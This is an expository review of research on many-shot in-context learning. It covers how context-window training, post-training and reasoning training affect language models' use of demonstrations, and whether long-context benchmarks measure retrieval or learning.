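If many-shot prompts fail because long text is rare in training, training on longer sequences from the start could help, but it can also make a model worse at short tasks (Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi, 2026, *Information Abundance Paradox*). The paper's explanation is that a model learns to store less information in its weights when the preceding text already contains what is needed to predict the next token, so it does worse when that text is missing or misleading.

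In one study, researchers pre-trained models with 20 million to 750 million parameters on 10 billion tokens from books at least 65,536 tokens long. They varied the model size and the training window, from 512 to 32,768 tokens, but kept the books and the number of training tokens the same. The tests included no demonstrations. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions and on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, improved up to a window of about 2,048 tokens and then declined. For predicting ordinary text, the best window was about 8,192 tokens. The pattern appeared at all four model sizes and, in further runs with the 259-million-parameter model, persisted under two other ways of encoding position.

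The best window was longer for tests with longer texts.

| Test | Average length (tokens) | Best training window (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank (predicting news text) | 28 | 512 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 65 | 2,048 |
| LAMBADA (predicting a passage's last word) | 88 | 2,048 |
| SuperGLUE | 135 | 2,048 |
| WikiSPAN (predicting Wikipedia text) | 504 | 8,192 |

This suggests that part of the decline may also occur because long windows give a model less practice with short contexts. In each window, only the first 135 tokens have fewer than 135 tokens before them. They make up 6.6 per cent of a 2,048-token window but 0.4 per cent of a 32,768-token one. A short question is therefore a rare kind of input for a model trained on the longest windows, so the experiment may partly measure the effect of a shift to shorter inputs, which is the opposite of the shift in a many-shot prompt.

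A fine-tuning experiment by Uzunoglu and colleagues avoids this problem. They trained copies of Qwen 3 models on exam questions, each preceded by eight short documents. Some copies saw only documents that supported the right answer, and others saw only documents from a different subject. At 14 billion parameters, the copy trained on relevant documents scored 89.8 per cent when the test supplied helpful documents, compared with 86.3 for the copy trained on unrelated ones. It did worse than that copy when the test supplied no documents (58.4 against 64.7) or misleading ones (28.5 against 43.0). The training prompts were of similar length, so the difference must come mainly from the relevance of the documents.

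Fine-tuning different layers separately also gave signs of where the change happens. Some copies of the model were fine-tuned only in their attention layers, and others only in their feed-forward layers, which earlier research links to stored knowledge. At 4 billion parameters, the attention-only copy scored 12 points lower than the feed-forward-only copy when the documents were misleading.

The theoretical argument is more modest. Let I_k(ρ) be the least information about a task that the weights must hold for a model with a k-token window to keep its error at or below ρ. For any longer window m, Uzunoglu and colleagues prove that

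I_m(ρ) ≤ I_k(ρ),

because a model with the longer window can always ignore the extra text and act like one with the shorter window. The weights therefore never need to hold more when the window grows, and may need to hold less. Whether training leads to a model that stores less is a separate question, which only experiments can answer.

In one experiment, they trained very small transformers, with at most 7.5 million parameters, on prompts with varying numbers of demonstrations followed by a query. At test time, the demonstrations followed either the correct rule or a consistent wrong one, such as copying a string of bits when the task was to flip each bit. For operations on bits and letters, the accuracy gap between the two conditions widened as the number of demonstrations in training increased. The gap did not change for digit-by-digit arithmetic, and it changed only with the longest prompts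 for a cipher that shifts every digit by the same amount.

Uzunoglu and colleagues call this reliance "context addiction". It could be an advantage when a many-shot prompt teaches an unfamiliar rule, because the user wants the model to follow the demonstrations even when they conflict with what it learned in training. The experiment cannot show whether accuracy falls when a prompt contains more demonstrations than the training prompts did, because each model received the same number in its training and test prompts.

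The paper also compares released models that differ in context window. The versions of Microsoft's Phi-3 with a 128,000-token window did worse than those with a 4,000-token window, and Olmo 3 did worse after long-context extension than before it. The long-window version was significantly worse in 20 of 23 comparisons, which used 0 to 10 demonstrations. But the window was not the only difference, because the long-window Phi-3 models also had additional post-training, and a third of the data in Olmo 3's extension stage were long academic documents. Ettinger and colleagues report that the smaller Olmo 3 model's mathematics score fell from 59.8 to 54.4 during extension, while its score on MMLU exam questions stayed at 66.9.

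These results show that training with long windows can hurt performance on short prompts, but none of the natural-language tests used a many-shot prompt. The relation between test length and the best window suggests that longer prompts would do better with longer windows. Across the five kinds of test in the table, the best window was 15 to 32 times the average length of the test texts. At that ratio, the best window for a 44,000-token prompt would be 660,000 to 1.4 million tokens. Those figures are much too far beyond the tested range to use as an estimate, but they give no reason to expect shorter training windows to help with many-shot prompts.

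## What post-training does to learning from examples

Most people who write many-shot prompts send them to post-trained models, so a shortage of long prompts or runs of demonstrations could matter in post-training as well as in pre-training. Post-training also strengthens particular ways of answering, which might make a model slower to adapt when examples call for a different one.

### What post-training data contain

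A typical fine-tuning example is a request followed by a good response, with no demonstrations. Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *Spectrum Tuning*, contrast this with their own method, which puts many examples of one task into each training sequence.

Reinforcement learning can involve much longer sequences, but it too usually covers one problem at a time. In DeepSeek's report on its reasoning model, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the training prompt for an early version, R1-Zero, consists of an instruction to think before answering and a single question. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, each up to 32,768 tokens long at first and up to 65,536 later. Training reinforced the answers that scored above their group's average for correctness and format. This gives a model practice using text from many thousands of tokens earlier, but that text is its own work on the same problem.

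Developers disagree about whether fine-tuning needs long examples. The ProLong recipe used only short instructions, and its model still did well on long-context tasks. *Instella* (2025), which describes a family of open models, however, reports that long instruction data notably improved long-context scores. The fine-tuning mixture had 1 billion tokens, with short and long data in a ratio of 4 to 6. Because long instruction data were scarce, the developers generated their own, with contexts of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. They later trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers no longer than 2,000 tokens, and long-context scores still improved. According to *OctoLong* (2026), the more recent evidence favours dedicated training on long sequences.

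Even a dedicated long-context stage may contain little long text. Apertus 1.5 has a stage that uses the model's full context window, but Xu and colleagues report that long text makes up only 1.0 per cent of the training mixture. Long material with images or audio makes up another 30.3 per cent, and the rest is short. They added the stage because fine-tuning on short examples biases attention towards nearby text and weakens retrieval over long distances.

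Much of the long material in post-training consists of questions about a document. *Training Long-Context Vision-Language Models Effectively with Generalization Beyond 128K Context* (2026) compared different proportions of questions that ask for facts from a document and questions that require reasoning about it. The best mixture had 80 per cent fact-finding questions. Records of software agents at work, such as those used for Mellum2, are another source. A record of an agent repairing a program can be as long as a many-shot prompt, but each command depends on the latest result and the whole record concerns one task. It doesn't require the model to infer a fixed rule from hundreds of independent examples.

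Some developers now add this kind of data before post-training begins. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a final phase of pre-training that included long examples in the style of fine-tuning data, as well as questions about long documents. The phase used 33 billion tokens, and 92 per cent of its training steps used sequences of about a million tokens, or roughly 29,000 such sequences. A base model trained this way has already had some instruction training, so comparing it with its post-trained version would understate the effect of instruction data.

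### A formula that separates habit from learning

Post-training could change how a model responds before it receives any examples, how quickly it learns from them, or how well it can do the task at all. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, propose a formula that keeps these effects apart. It treats the model as a reasoner that is unsure which task the prompt demonstrates and updates its belief with each example by Bayes' theorem. With one intended task and one alternative, the expected probability of the correct output after n demonstrations is

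p(n) = (ρ₊P₊^(Kn+1) + ρ₋P₋^(Kn+1)) / (ρ₊P₊^(Kn) + ρ₋P₋^(Kn)).

The priors ρ₊ and ρ₋ are the probabilities that the model gives to the intended task and the alternative before any demonstrations. P₊ is the probability it would give to the correct output if ρ₊ were 1, and P₋ is the probability it would give to that output if ρ₋ were 1. K is the learning efficiency, which measures how much evidence the model takes from each demonstration.

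The table shows how changes in the prior and in K affect a hypothetical case with P₊ = 0.8 and P₋ = 0.2. The original model has ρ₊ = 0.1 and K = 0.1.

| Demonstrations | Original model | Prior ρ₊ lowered to 0.001 | Efficiency K lowered to 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 20% | 26% |
| 10 | 38% | 20% | 28% |
| 50 | 79% | 50% | 38% |
| 100 | 80% | 80% | 58% |
| 500 | 80% | 80% | 80% |

The two tasks become equally likely after

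n = ln(ρ₋/ρ₊) / (K ln(P₊/P₋))

demonstrations, which is about 16 for the original model, 50 with the lower prior and 79 with the lower efficiency. Lowering the prior delays the rise by a fixed number of demonstrations, while dividing K by five makes every stage take five times as long. Both disadvantages disappear with enough demonstrations. Only a lower P₊ reduces the final level. If post-training merely changed the prior, its effect would be large in few-shot prompts and almost absent in many-shot ones.

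The formula can't describe a curve that turns down, because each demonstration shifts belief towards the task that predicts the examples best. Arora and colleagues found that many models got worse near the end of their context windows, so they fitted the formula only to the first 90 per cent of each window. Their results therefore do little to explain why accuracy falls in very long prompts.

One study compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B on reasoning questions, personality questionnaires and behaviours that developers try to suppress. Instruction tuning lowered the prior probability of the unwanted behaviours, but the model could still learn them from examples in the prompt. On most of the other tests, the instruction-tuned version learned from examples better than the base model, whose performance degraded somewhat. This is evidence against the idea that post-training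 generally damages in-context learning, though it comes from a single pair of models.

It is less certain that the fitted prior and efficiency describe anything real inside the model. Across seven instruction-tuned models, three rival formulas without a Bayesian interpretation fitted the curves about equally well, and Arora and colleagues do not claim to have shown that language models are Bayesian. They also trained small transformers on sequences from five artificial sources and fine-tuned them to favour one source. Small amounts of fine-tuning mainly changed the prior, but preference training also lowered the probability of correct outputs for every source, including the favoured one. This corresponds to a lower P₊, which extra demonstrations would not repair.

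### Base models and their post-trained versions

Sorensen and colleagues argue that the effect of post-training depends on what the demonstrations are for. Some demonstrations only elicit a skill the model already has, such as answering exam questions. Others supply information the model lacks, such as how a particular person answered earlier survey questions, and the model must let this information override its usual answer. The researchers call this ability in-context steerability.

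Sorensen and colleagues tested base and post-trained versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen 3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B on more than 90 tasks, many of which involve predicting an individual's opinions or preferences. On tasks with a fixed set of answers, post-training significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in 7. On eight general capability tests, it raised accuracy in 8 of 24 comparisons and lowered it in 2. They gave each post-trained model the base model's prompt and two chat-style versions and reported the best result, so an unfamiliar layout probably doesn't explain the difference.

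Accuracy often fell only slightly. The table shows results for predicting one person's answers to the World Values Survey, an international poll, averaged over 1 to 21 demonstrations. Loss is the average negative log-probability of the person's actual answer.

| Model | Base accuracy (%) | Post-trained accuracy (%) | Base loss | Post-trained loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 42.1 | 40.4 | 1.50 | 4.10 |
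| Qwen 3 14B | 41.1 | 40.6 | 1.74 | 4.35 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.6 | 39.4 | 1.57 | 1.76 |

A loss of 1.50 corresponds to a typical probability of 22 per cent for the right answer, and a loss of 4.10 to 1.7 per cent. Post-trained Gemma gave the right answer nearly as often as the base model, but it was far more confident when it was wrong. This overconfidence matters to anyone who uses the model's probabilities or samples many answers, but it would barely show in the accuracy curves that researchers usually draw for many-shot prompts.

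Sorensen and colleagues suggest that post-training may create priors too strong for demonstrations to override or train models too heavily on questions with one right answer, but they did not test either explanation. If strong priors were the only cause, Arora and colleagues' formula predicts that the post-trained models would catch up as they were given more demonstrations. Sorensen and colleagues' experiment could not have detected this, because its prompts held at most 1,024 tokens and the published scores are averages over all numbers of demonstrations.

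Spectrum Tuning, a proposed remedy, fine-tunes a base model on sequences of task examples in random order, usually preceded by a task description. The model learns to predict only the outputs. On held-out tasks with fixed answers, the tuned models had lower loss than the base models in 14 of 15 comparisons. Their accuracy was about the same in 10, higher in 3 and lower in 2.

When Spectrum Tuning started from the post-trained models instead, it brought their average loss to within 8 per cent of the standard version's. Without it, their loss was 2.6 times as high as the standard version's. So post-training had not destroyed the ability to use examples, and a fairly small amount of further training restored it.

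But runs of demonstrations may not have been what mattered in the training. In another variant, the model learned only from the first output in each sequence, before it had seen any demonstrations. Its accuracy matched the standard version's, and its loss was only 3 per cent higher. Training without demonstrations therefore barely harmed the model's ability to use them, which counts against the idea that their absence from instruction data causes the problem. However, this run used only 38,800 sequences, and full post-training might have a larger effect.

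### Worked solutions and reasoning models

Whether more demonstrations help with mathematics seems to depend on the model's post-training. In *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave four ordinary instruction-tuned models and four reasoning models prompts with up to 128 worked solutions. The ordinary models came from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, and the reasoning models were QwQ 32B, DeepSeek-R1 and two versions of Qwen 3. The tasks included competition mathematics and DetectiveQA, which asks questions about detective novels.

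The ordinary models improved steadily on classification as demonstrations were added, but their scores on reasoning tasks were unstable and often fell. Even Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, lost accuracy on mathematics. Results for smaller models were more mixed when Chung and colleagues repeated the test on geometry with new demonstrations in five random orders. Between 16 and 90 demonstrations, the average for Qwen 2.5 14B fell from 58.4 to 57.4 per cent, a change no larger than the variation between orders. The average for Llama 3.1 8B rose from 23.6 to 32.8 per cent, although its scores varied widely with the order.

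QwQ and DeepSeek-R1 improved consistently on mathematics. Chung and colleagues describe similar gains for Qwen 3, but its individual curves are less regular. The table gives percentage accuracy for the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3 and for GPT-5.2, an OpenAI reasoning model they used in a further test.

| Model | Task | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | Geometry | 66.2 | 65.8 | 65.1 | 73.1 |
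| Qwen 3 14B | Number theory | 86.7 | 88.0 | 86.3 | 90.9 |
| Qwen 3 14B | DetectiveQA | 76.0 | 74.0 | 70.8 | 72.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | Geometry | 76.0 | 74.7 | 75.4 | 75.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | Number theory | 89.6 | 91.1 | 88.6 | 91.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | DetectiveQA | 80.5 | 82.5 | 83.8 | 85.7 |

Qwen's gain on geometry came entirely between 64 and 128 demonstrations. The test has 479 geometry problems, so the rise from 66.2 to 73.1 per cent means 33 more correct answers. That is more than twice the standard error of the difference, even treating the two scores as independent. On number theory, the repeat test with five demonstration orders showed a smoother rise, from 86.3 to 91.2 per cent. On DetectiveQA, however, Qwen did worse with 128 demonstrations than with 16.

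The geometry result also bears on prompt length. Chung and colleagues say that a geometry solution can be about 30 times as long as a Banking-77 demonstration, or some 800 tokens. At that length, 128 solutions take about 105,000 tokens. Qwen 3 14B did best with the longest prompt, even though the experimenters had to stretch its position encoding to fit prompts of this size. Either length shift must have done little harm there, or the demonstrations must have more than made up for it.

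The difference between ordinary and reasoning models doesn't show that reasoning training caused the gains. Qwen 3 is a later generation than Qwen 2.5, with different pre-training data, and DeepSeek-R1 has nearly ten times as many parameters as the largest ordinary model in the study. A fair test would compare two copies of one base model whose post-training differed only in the reasoning stage.

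Chung and colleagues came closer to this by switching off the thinking mode of Qwen 3, which leaves the weights unchanged. With 128 demonstrations, switching it off lowered the 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 73.1 to 65.8 per cent on geometry and from 91.3 to 88.2 per cent on number theory, but left it at 72.7 per cent on DetectiveQA. The 8-billion-parameter model lost between 2.6 and 4.8 percentage points on all three tasks. Chung and colleagues take this as evidence that thinking lets the model use the demonstrations. But thinking normally improves accuracy on mathematics even without demonstrations, and the comparison covers only prompts with 128. Supporting their interpretation would require showing that thinking helps more with 128 demonstrations than with 16.

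Thinking also became shorter with more demonstrations. On geometry, Qwen 3 14B used 24 per cent fewer thinking tokens with 128 demonstrations than with 16, and its accuracy rose. In Rodionov and colleagues' experiments with unrelated text, shorter reasoning came with lower accuracy. The model may need to explore less when the prompt contains relevant methods, so shorter reasoning doesn't always mean that a long prompt is harmful.

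To check whether the solution methods mattered, Chung and colleagues kept every geometry problem and its answer but replaced all the solutions with a copy of the first one. With 16 demonstrations, this made little or no difference. With 128, accuracy fell from 67.0 to 65.8 per cent for the smaller Qwen 3 model and from 73.1 to 70.6 per cent for the larger one. Those drops amount to 6 and 12 problems and could easily be chance. With the altered prompts, the smaller model kept most of its gain from extra demonstrations, and the larger model kept about half. Much of the improvement must therefore have come from something other than the individual solutions, perhaps the problems and their answers.

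### Order and style of the solutions

In classification, the order of the demonstrations matters less as their number grows. Chung and colleagues report the opposite for reasoning tasks, where the standard deviation of accuracy across five random orders increased with the number of demonstrations. Their repeat test only partly supports this. For Qwen 2.5 14B on geometry, the standard deviation rose from 0.8 points with 16 demonstrations to 1.6 with 90. For Qwen 3 14B on number theory, it was 0.9 points with 16 and 0.8 with 128. Five orders give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, and the trend may hold for only some models and tasks.

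The study also introduced a method that orders the solutions so that the subject changes gradually from one to the next. It represents each solution's meaning as a point in space and looks for a path through the points with few sharp turns. With 64 geometry solutions, this raised the score of GPT-5.2, one of the newer reasoning models in the study, from 75.4 to 80.8 per cent. With the same method, the model scored 81.2 per cent on 16 solutions but only 76.0 on 128. Reasoning training evidently doesn't guarantee that scores rise as demonstrations are added, even in an order meant to help.

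The style of the solutions can have a larger effect than their number. With 16 geometry demonstrations, Llama 3.1 8B scored 23.6 per cent when the solutions came from the dataset and 35.6 per cent when it had written them itself. Chung and colleagues had even selected only those of its solutions that had wrong answers. Qwen 3 14B also did better on number theory with its own solutions, by 3 to 4.5 points at every number of demonstrations tested. The researchers suggest that a model learns more easily from text that resembles what it would write.

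This is evidence for a distribution shift unrelated to length or to long runs of examples. Post-training teaches a model a particular way of setting out solutions, which may differ from a textbook's. The model's own solutions may also include more intermediate steps, which would make them more useful regardless of style. Rewriting the dataset's solutions in the model's style, without adding steps, would help distinguish these explanations.

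### DeepSeek's advice against few-shot prompts

DeepSeek's own report seems to contradict the gains that Chung and colleagues found for DeepSeek-R1. *DeepSeek-R1* says that "few-shot prompting consistently degrades its performance" and advises users to describe the problem and the output format without giving examples. The passage gives no figures and doesn't name the tasks.

Demonstrations can help DeepSeek-R1, so it is too strong to say that they consistently degrade its performance. In *Explainable Sentiment Analysis with DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the model sorted Amazon reviews into five levels of approval. Its accuracy rose from 76.8 per cent without demonstrations to 91.3 per cent with 30, its best result in tests of up to 50. The boundaries between neighbouring levels are partly conventional, so the examples probably gave R1 information it couldn't have worked out by reasoning.

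For mathematics, both findings can hold because they cover different numbers of demonstrations. DeepSeek compared a few examples with none, while the scores that Chung and colleagues tabulate for other reasoning models begin at 16 demonstrations. Accuracy can fall with the first examples and recover as more are added. In Ou and colleagues' *AdapShot* tests, Qwen 2.5 7B scored lower on GSM8K with 8 demonstrations than with none, but higher with 512.

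R1's training makes an early drop plausible. Its reinforcement learning began from questions without examples, and a short textbook solution placed before the question may lead the model to imitate a style that suits it less well than its own. A larger set of solutions might provide enough useful information to outweigh this disadvantage. The two findings would conflict only if, on the same problems where Chung and colleagues found steady gains, R1 did worse with a few examples than with none and continued to do worse with 128. Testing R1 on those problems with 0, 4, 16 and 128 examples would show whether the findings conflict, and whether a many-shot prompt improves on having no examples or only makes up for the harm done by the first few.

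## Whether long-context tests measure retrieval or learning

Developers compare training recipes by testing the resulting models, so their choice of tests influences which abilities a model ends up with. Most long-context tests measure whether a model can find something in a long text. If learning from a thousand demonstrations takes a different ability, a model could score well on these tests and still make poor use of a many-shot prompt.

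### How needle tests work

In the basic "needle in a haystack" test, the experimenter hides one sentence in a long run of unrelated essays and asks about it at the end. *RULER* (Hsieh, Sun and colleagues, 2024) uses sentences that give a "magic number" for a key word. The question names the key word, and the model gets the point if its output contains the right number. It can succeed by finding that word in the text and copying the number that follows. The rest of the text doesn't affect the answer. By contrast, when a model labels bank customers' messages from demonstrations, a new message seldom matches any demonstration exactly, so the model has to work out which differences between messages affect the label.

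The RULER benchmark adds harder tasks to the basic test of finding the magic number for a key word in a long text. In some, the text also gives magic numbers for other key words, and in the most extreme version these decoys make up the whole text. In others, the model has to find several numbers. In variable tracking, statements such as "X2 = X1" are scattered through the text, and the model has to list every variable that equals a given number. Two tasks involve finding the most frequent words in a long list. In the remaining tasks, the model answers a question about a paragraph hidden among unrelated ones.

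Only RULER's two word-counting tasks require evidence from the whole text. A request for eight numbers is eight separate lookups, and variable tracking depends on a few short statements. Hsieh and colleagues define a model's effective length as the longest prompt at which its average score across all 13 RULER tasks exceeds 85.6 per cent, the score of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 at 4,000 tokens. A model with perfect scores on the other 11 tasks would pass with 7 per cent on the two word-counting tasks.

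Even so, RULER was much harder than the basic test. Hsieh and colleagues tested 17 long-context models with advertised windows of at least 32,000 tokens. All were nearly perfect on the basic test, but only ten stayed above the threshold on RULER at 32,000 tokens. The prompt for one of RULER's word-counting tasks begins with a single worked example, and at 128,000 tokens more than 80 per cent of the answers from Yi-34B, an open model, were text copied from that example. It never did this in short prompts. Hsieh and colleagues warn that they could not check whether RULER's tasks are good stand-ins for realistic ones.

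MRCR (multi-round coreference resolution) is a more demanding retrieval test that Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2024. The prompt is a long conversation in which a user keeps asking for short pieces of writing, and some of the requests are identical, such as several for a poem about tapirs. The model must then reproduce, say, the second of those poems. The public version that OpenAI released in 2025 scores the output from 0 to 1 by its similarity to the right passage, and gives 0 if the output doesn't begin with a specified random string. The model has to keep track of the order of the requests as well as match words. But the answer is still one passage to copy, and combining the poems would not help.

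### Needle scores and many-shot scores

*HELMET* (Yen, Gao and colleagues, 2024) tests 59 models on seven kinds of long-context task, including retrieval tests and many-shot prompts, at lengths of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. The retrieval tests are several of RULER's needle tasks and one in which the model looks up an entry in a long list of keys and values. The many-shot prompts use the same five classification datasets as Bertsch and colleagues, but replace each label's name with a number. A model that sees "23" instead of "lost or stolen card" can't guess the label from its meaning and has to learn from the demonstrations which inputs it applies to.

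Scores on the two kinds of task often moved in opposite directions as prompts got longer.

| Model | Retrieval, 8,000 tokens | Retrieval, 128,000 | Many-shot, 8,000 | Many-shot, 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProLong | 99.4 | 98.8 | 69.1 | 86.5 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 100.0 | 99.9 | 82.6 | 86.3 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 93.2 | 82.4 | 79.9 | 48.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 93.5 | 91.2 | 74.2 | 28.1 |
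| Qwen 2.5 7B (million-token version) | 96.9 | 86.0 | 70.8 | 47.1 |
| Mistral Nemo | 99.9 | 14.6 | 68.6 | 84.0 |
| Ministral 8B | 98.9 | 12.8 | 71.3 | 84.4 |

At 128,000 tokens, Gemini 1.5 Flash could still find facts, but its many-shot accuracy fell by 46 points. Mistral Nemo lost nearly all its ability to find facts at that length, yet it classified better than it did with short prompts. Across the 22 models whose scores Yen and colleagues tabulate, the rank correlation between retrieval and many-shot scores at 128,000 tokens is about 0.23, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. With 22 models, a correlation this small could easily be due to chance.

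Mistral Nemo's results make sense if it uses only the last part of a long prompt. Such a model would miss most needles, because they can be anywhere in the prompt, but it would still see the labels in a many-shot prompt, because they recur throughout. The last 16,000 tokens of a Clinic-150 prompt hold about 700 demonstrations, or nearly five per label, which is enough for good accuracy. A poor needle score is therefore weak evidence that a model will fail at many-shot classification.

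The opposite pattern is harder to explain. Yen and colleagues suggest that heavy instruction tuning may harm in-context learning, because many open models did better than commercial ones on the many-shot tasks. But tuning can't always be harmful, because the August version of GPT-4o scored 38 points higher than the May version at 128,000 tokens. Formatting errors may also account for some of the wrong answers.

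The basic needle test predicts even less, because most models score close to either 100 per cent or zero. Among 35 instruction-tuned models, its rank correlation with each kind of realistic task was at most 0.8, and RULER's average score was only slightly more predictive. Yen and colleagues built HELMET's retrieval tests from the synthetic tasks that best predicted realistic ones, so an especially poor choice of needle test does not explain the weak relation to many-shot scores.

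### How far many-shot classification is itself retrieval

HELMET's many-shot tasks all involve sorting short texts into classes, which a model might do largely by looking up similar examples. Bertsch and colleagues tested this by restricting attention between demonstrations. Normally, each demonstration can attend to all earlier ones, so the model could build up a general account of the labels as it reads. In the restricted version, the researchers divided the demonstrations into blocks and let each demonstration attend only to its own block, the one or two blocks just before it, and the first block in the prompt. The new message could still attend to everything.

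The table shows accuracy on Banking-77 for the 80,000-token Llama 2, with 500 demonstrations in blocks of 50.

| Blocks that a demonstration could attend to | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| All earlier blocks and its own | 80.0 |
| Its own, the two before it and the first | 77.5 |
| Its own, the one before it and the first | 75.1 |
| Its own and the first | 62.2 |
| Its own and the one before it | 51.2 |
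| Its own only | 18.7 |

With access to two neighbouring blocks and the first one, the model kept 97 per cent of its normal accuracy. The first block matters partly because transformers tend to put a lot of attention on the first tokens of a text, whatever those tokens contain, and cutting off access to them disrupts the model. The very low score in the last row therefore doesn't prove that demonstrations need information from distant ones.

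Bertsch and colleagues also varied the size and number of blocks. Accuracy was close to zero when blocks had fewer than ten demonstrations. When blocks were larger, adding more blocks raised accuracy sharply, although each demonstration still attended to few others. They conclude that long prompts help mainly by giving the model more examples to look up.

With blocks of 50, the restriction still lets a demonstration attend to as many as 199 others, or 40 per cent of a 500-demonstration prompt. Zou and colleagues object that the comparison may be biased because block attention gives the model access to more demonstrations. This objection doesn't apply to the results in the table, where every version had the same 500 demonstrations.

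A more serious limit is that the model could still attend to all the demonstrations at once when it processed the new message. A model that combined evidence from hundreds of them would pass this test as easily as one that copied the label of the closest match. The experiment shows that the model doesn't need to process each demonstration in the context of distant ones, but not how many demonstrations contribute to an answer.

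The shrinking advantage of similar demonstrations over random ones on Banking-77 also supports the lookup explanation. A random demonstration has roughly a 1 in 77 chance of having the right label, so 1,500 of them include about 19 that do. A long random prompt therefore already contains similar examples, and the model's attention can pick them out. The 4.9-point gap that remained at 1,500 demonstrations could exist even if attention does this well, because the keyword search chose from all 10,003 training examples, and a random 1,500 of them include the single closest match only 15 per cent of the time.

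When Bertsch and colleagues sorted the demonstrations by label, accuracy on Clinic-150 fell sharply. Lookup alone does not explain this, because the most similar examples were still in the prompt and only their positions had changed. They infer that the model must read a demonstration near others with different labels to use it well, and that this works only over short distances. The failure of very small blocks fits that explanation. A simpler explanation may be that the model tends to repeat the last label it saw, since a sorted prompt ends with a run of one label. If so, most of the wrong answers should be that label.

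### Similar-sample and all-sample tasks

Zou and colleagues built ManyICLBench to test both lookup and learning from the whole set of demonstrations. They started with 21 tasks and compared what happened when they removed different demonstrations from the prompt. Their measure, the sample learning ratio, is

SLR = (1/7) Σₗ P_least(l) / P_most(l),

where l is the prompt length and takes seven values, doubling from 1,000 to 64,000 tokens. P_least is the model's score after the researchers remove the tenth of the demonstrations least similar to the question, and P_most is its score after they remove the most similar tenth. They measured similarity with a keyword search.

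Suppose at one length a model labels 80 per cent of bank messages correctly without the least similar demonstrations and 64 per cent without the most similar. The ratio at that length is 80/64, or 1.25. If the ratios at the seven lengths are 1.10, 1.15, 1.20, 1.25, 1.25, 1.25 and 1.20, the SLR is their average, 1.20. On a mathematics task, the two scores might be 50 and 49.5 per cent, for a ratio of 1.01. A high value means the model depends on the most similar demonstrations.

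All the classification tasks had high ratios, although the ratio was lower for DialogRE, in which the model identifies how two people in a television script are related. The other tasks had ratios close to 1, except for a puzzle in which the model names the shape drawn by a string of graphics commands, a task similar to classification.

Removing similar demonstrations can also remove the right label from the prompt. To check for this, Zou and colleagues replaced the similar demonstrations with dissimilar ones that had the same labels. Performance still fell more on classification than on other tasks, but less than when the demonstrations were removed, so missing labels had probably inflated the original ratios. They also tested Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2 72B on Banking-77 and Clinic-150 with only the most similar tenth of the demonstrations. Both models did almost as well as with the full prompt,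 especially at greater lengths. This is more direct evidence of lookup than the attention experiment, because it shows that the other 90 per cent of the demonstrations added little.

The benchmark has 16 tasks. Five are similar-sample tasks: Banking-77, Clinic-150, the 50-label version of TREC, DialogRE and the shapes puzzle. The other 11 are all-sample tasks: five sets of mathematics problems, news summarisation, two sets of science questions, and three puzzles (sorting words, closing brackets and finding translation errors). Zou and colleagues left out translation because results depend on how well a model knows each language, and an emotion dataset because its labels are too subjective.

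They tested Gemini 1.5 Pro and 11 open models with 3.8 to 123 billion parameters. The table shows nine of the open models. Each score is an average over the tasks in the group, and the number in brackets is the prompt length in tokens at which the model did best.

| Model | Similar-sample, best | Similar-sample, 128,000 | All-sample, best | All-sample, 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini | 57.3 (32,000) | 48.7 | 33.5 (1,000) | 25.8 |
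| Phi-3 Medium | 61.2 (32,000) | 45.3 | 41.6 (1,000) | 28.3 |
| Mistral Nemo | 65.5 (32,000) | 61.7 | 39.3 (4,000) | 27.1 |
| Mistral Large | 79.5 (32,000) | 61.9 | 61.5 (1,000) | 16.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.6 (64,000) | 65.9 | 41.3 (4,000) | 34.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 78.5 (64,000) | 65.6 | 56.4 (16,000) | 18.6 |
| Qwen2 7B | 66.9 (64,000) | 66.4 | 45.5 (16,000) | 34.0 |
| Qwen2 72B | 77.5 (64,000) | 77.5 | 51.0 (16,000) | 48.2 |
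| GLM-4 9B | 72.9 (128,000) | 72.9 | 42.8 (8,000) | 39.1 |

On the similar-sample tasks, all nine models did best with at least 32,000 tokens. On the all-sample tasks, they all did best with 16,000 or fewer, and three did best with the shortest prompts. Larger models were not less prone to decline as prompts grew. Mistral Large, with 123 billion parameters, had the highest all-sample score at 1,000 tokens and the lowest at 128,000.

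Zou and colleagues interpret the early declines as difficulty understanding the demonstrations as a whole. But a ratio near 1 doesn't prove that a task requires all the demonstrations. The ratio would also be near 1 if the model didn't use them and relied on what it learned in training. It could also be near 1 if the model relied on similar examples, because a keyword search may miss relevant similarities. For example, two geometry problems can need the same method but share few words.

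For some of these tasks, the demonstrations evidently contribute little. Between 1,000 and 64,000 tokens, Qwen2 72B gained 41 points on the similar-sample tasks, but its best gain on the all-sample tasks was 3 points. When demonstrations help that little, even slight harm from a longer prompt is enough to make scores fall.

Zou and colleagues checked for this by giving Llama 3.1 70B prompts of 2,000 to 64,000 tokens, filled either with new demonstrations or with copies of those in the 1,000-token prompt. On two of the all-sample tasks (one set of science questions and word sorting), the copies did as well as new demonstrations. The researchers therefore defined a stricter group of nine tasks. Llama's scores on this group rose from 45.5 at 1,000 tokens to 49.8 at 32,000 and then fell to 13.9 at 128,000, much as before. The check is useful but not conclusive, because heavy repetition might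 itself lower scores and so make new demonstrations look better.

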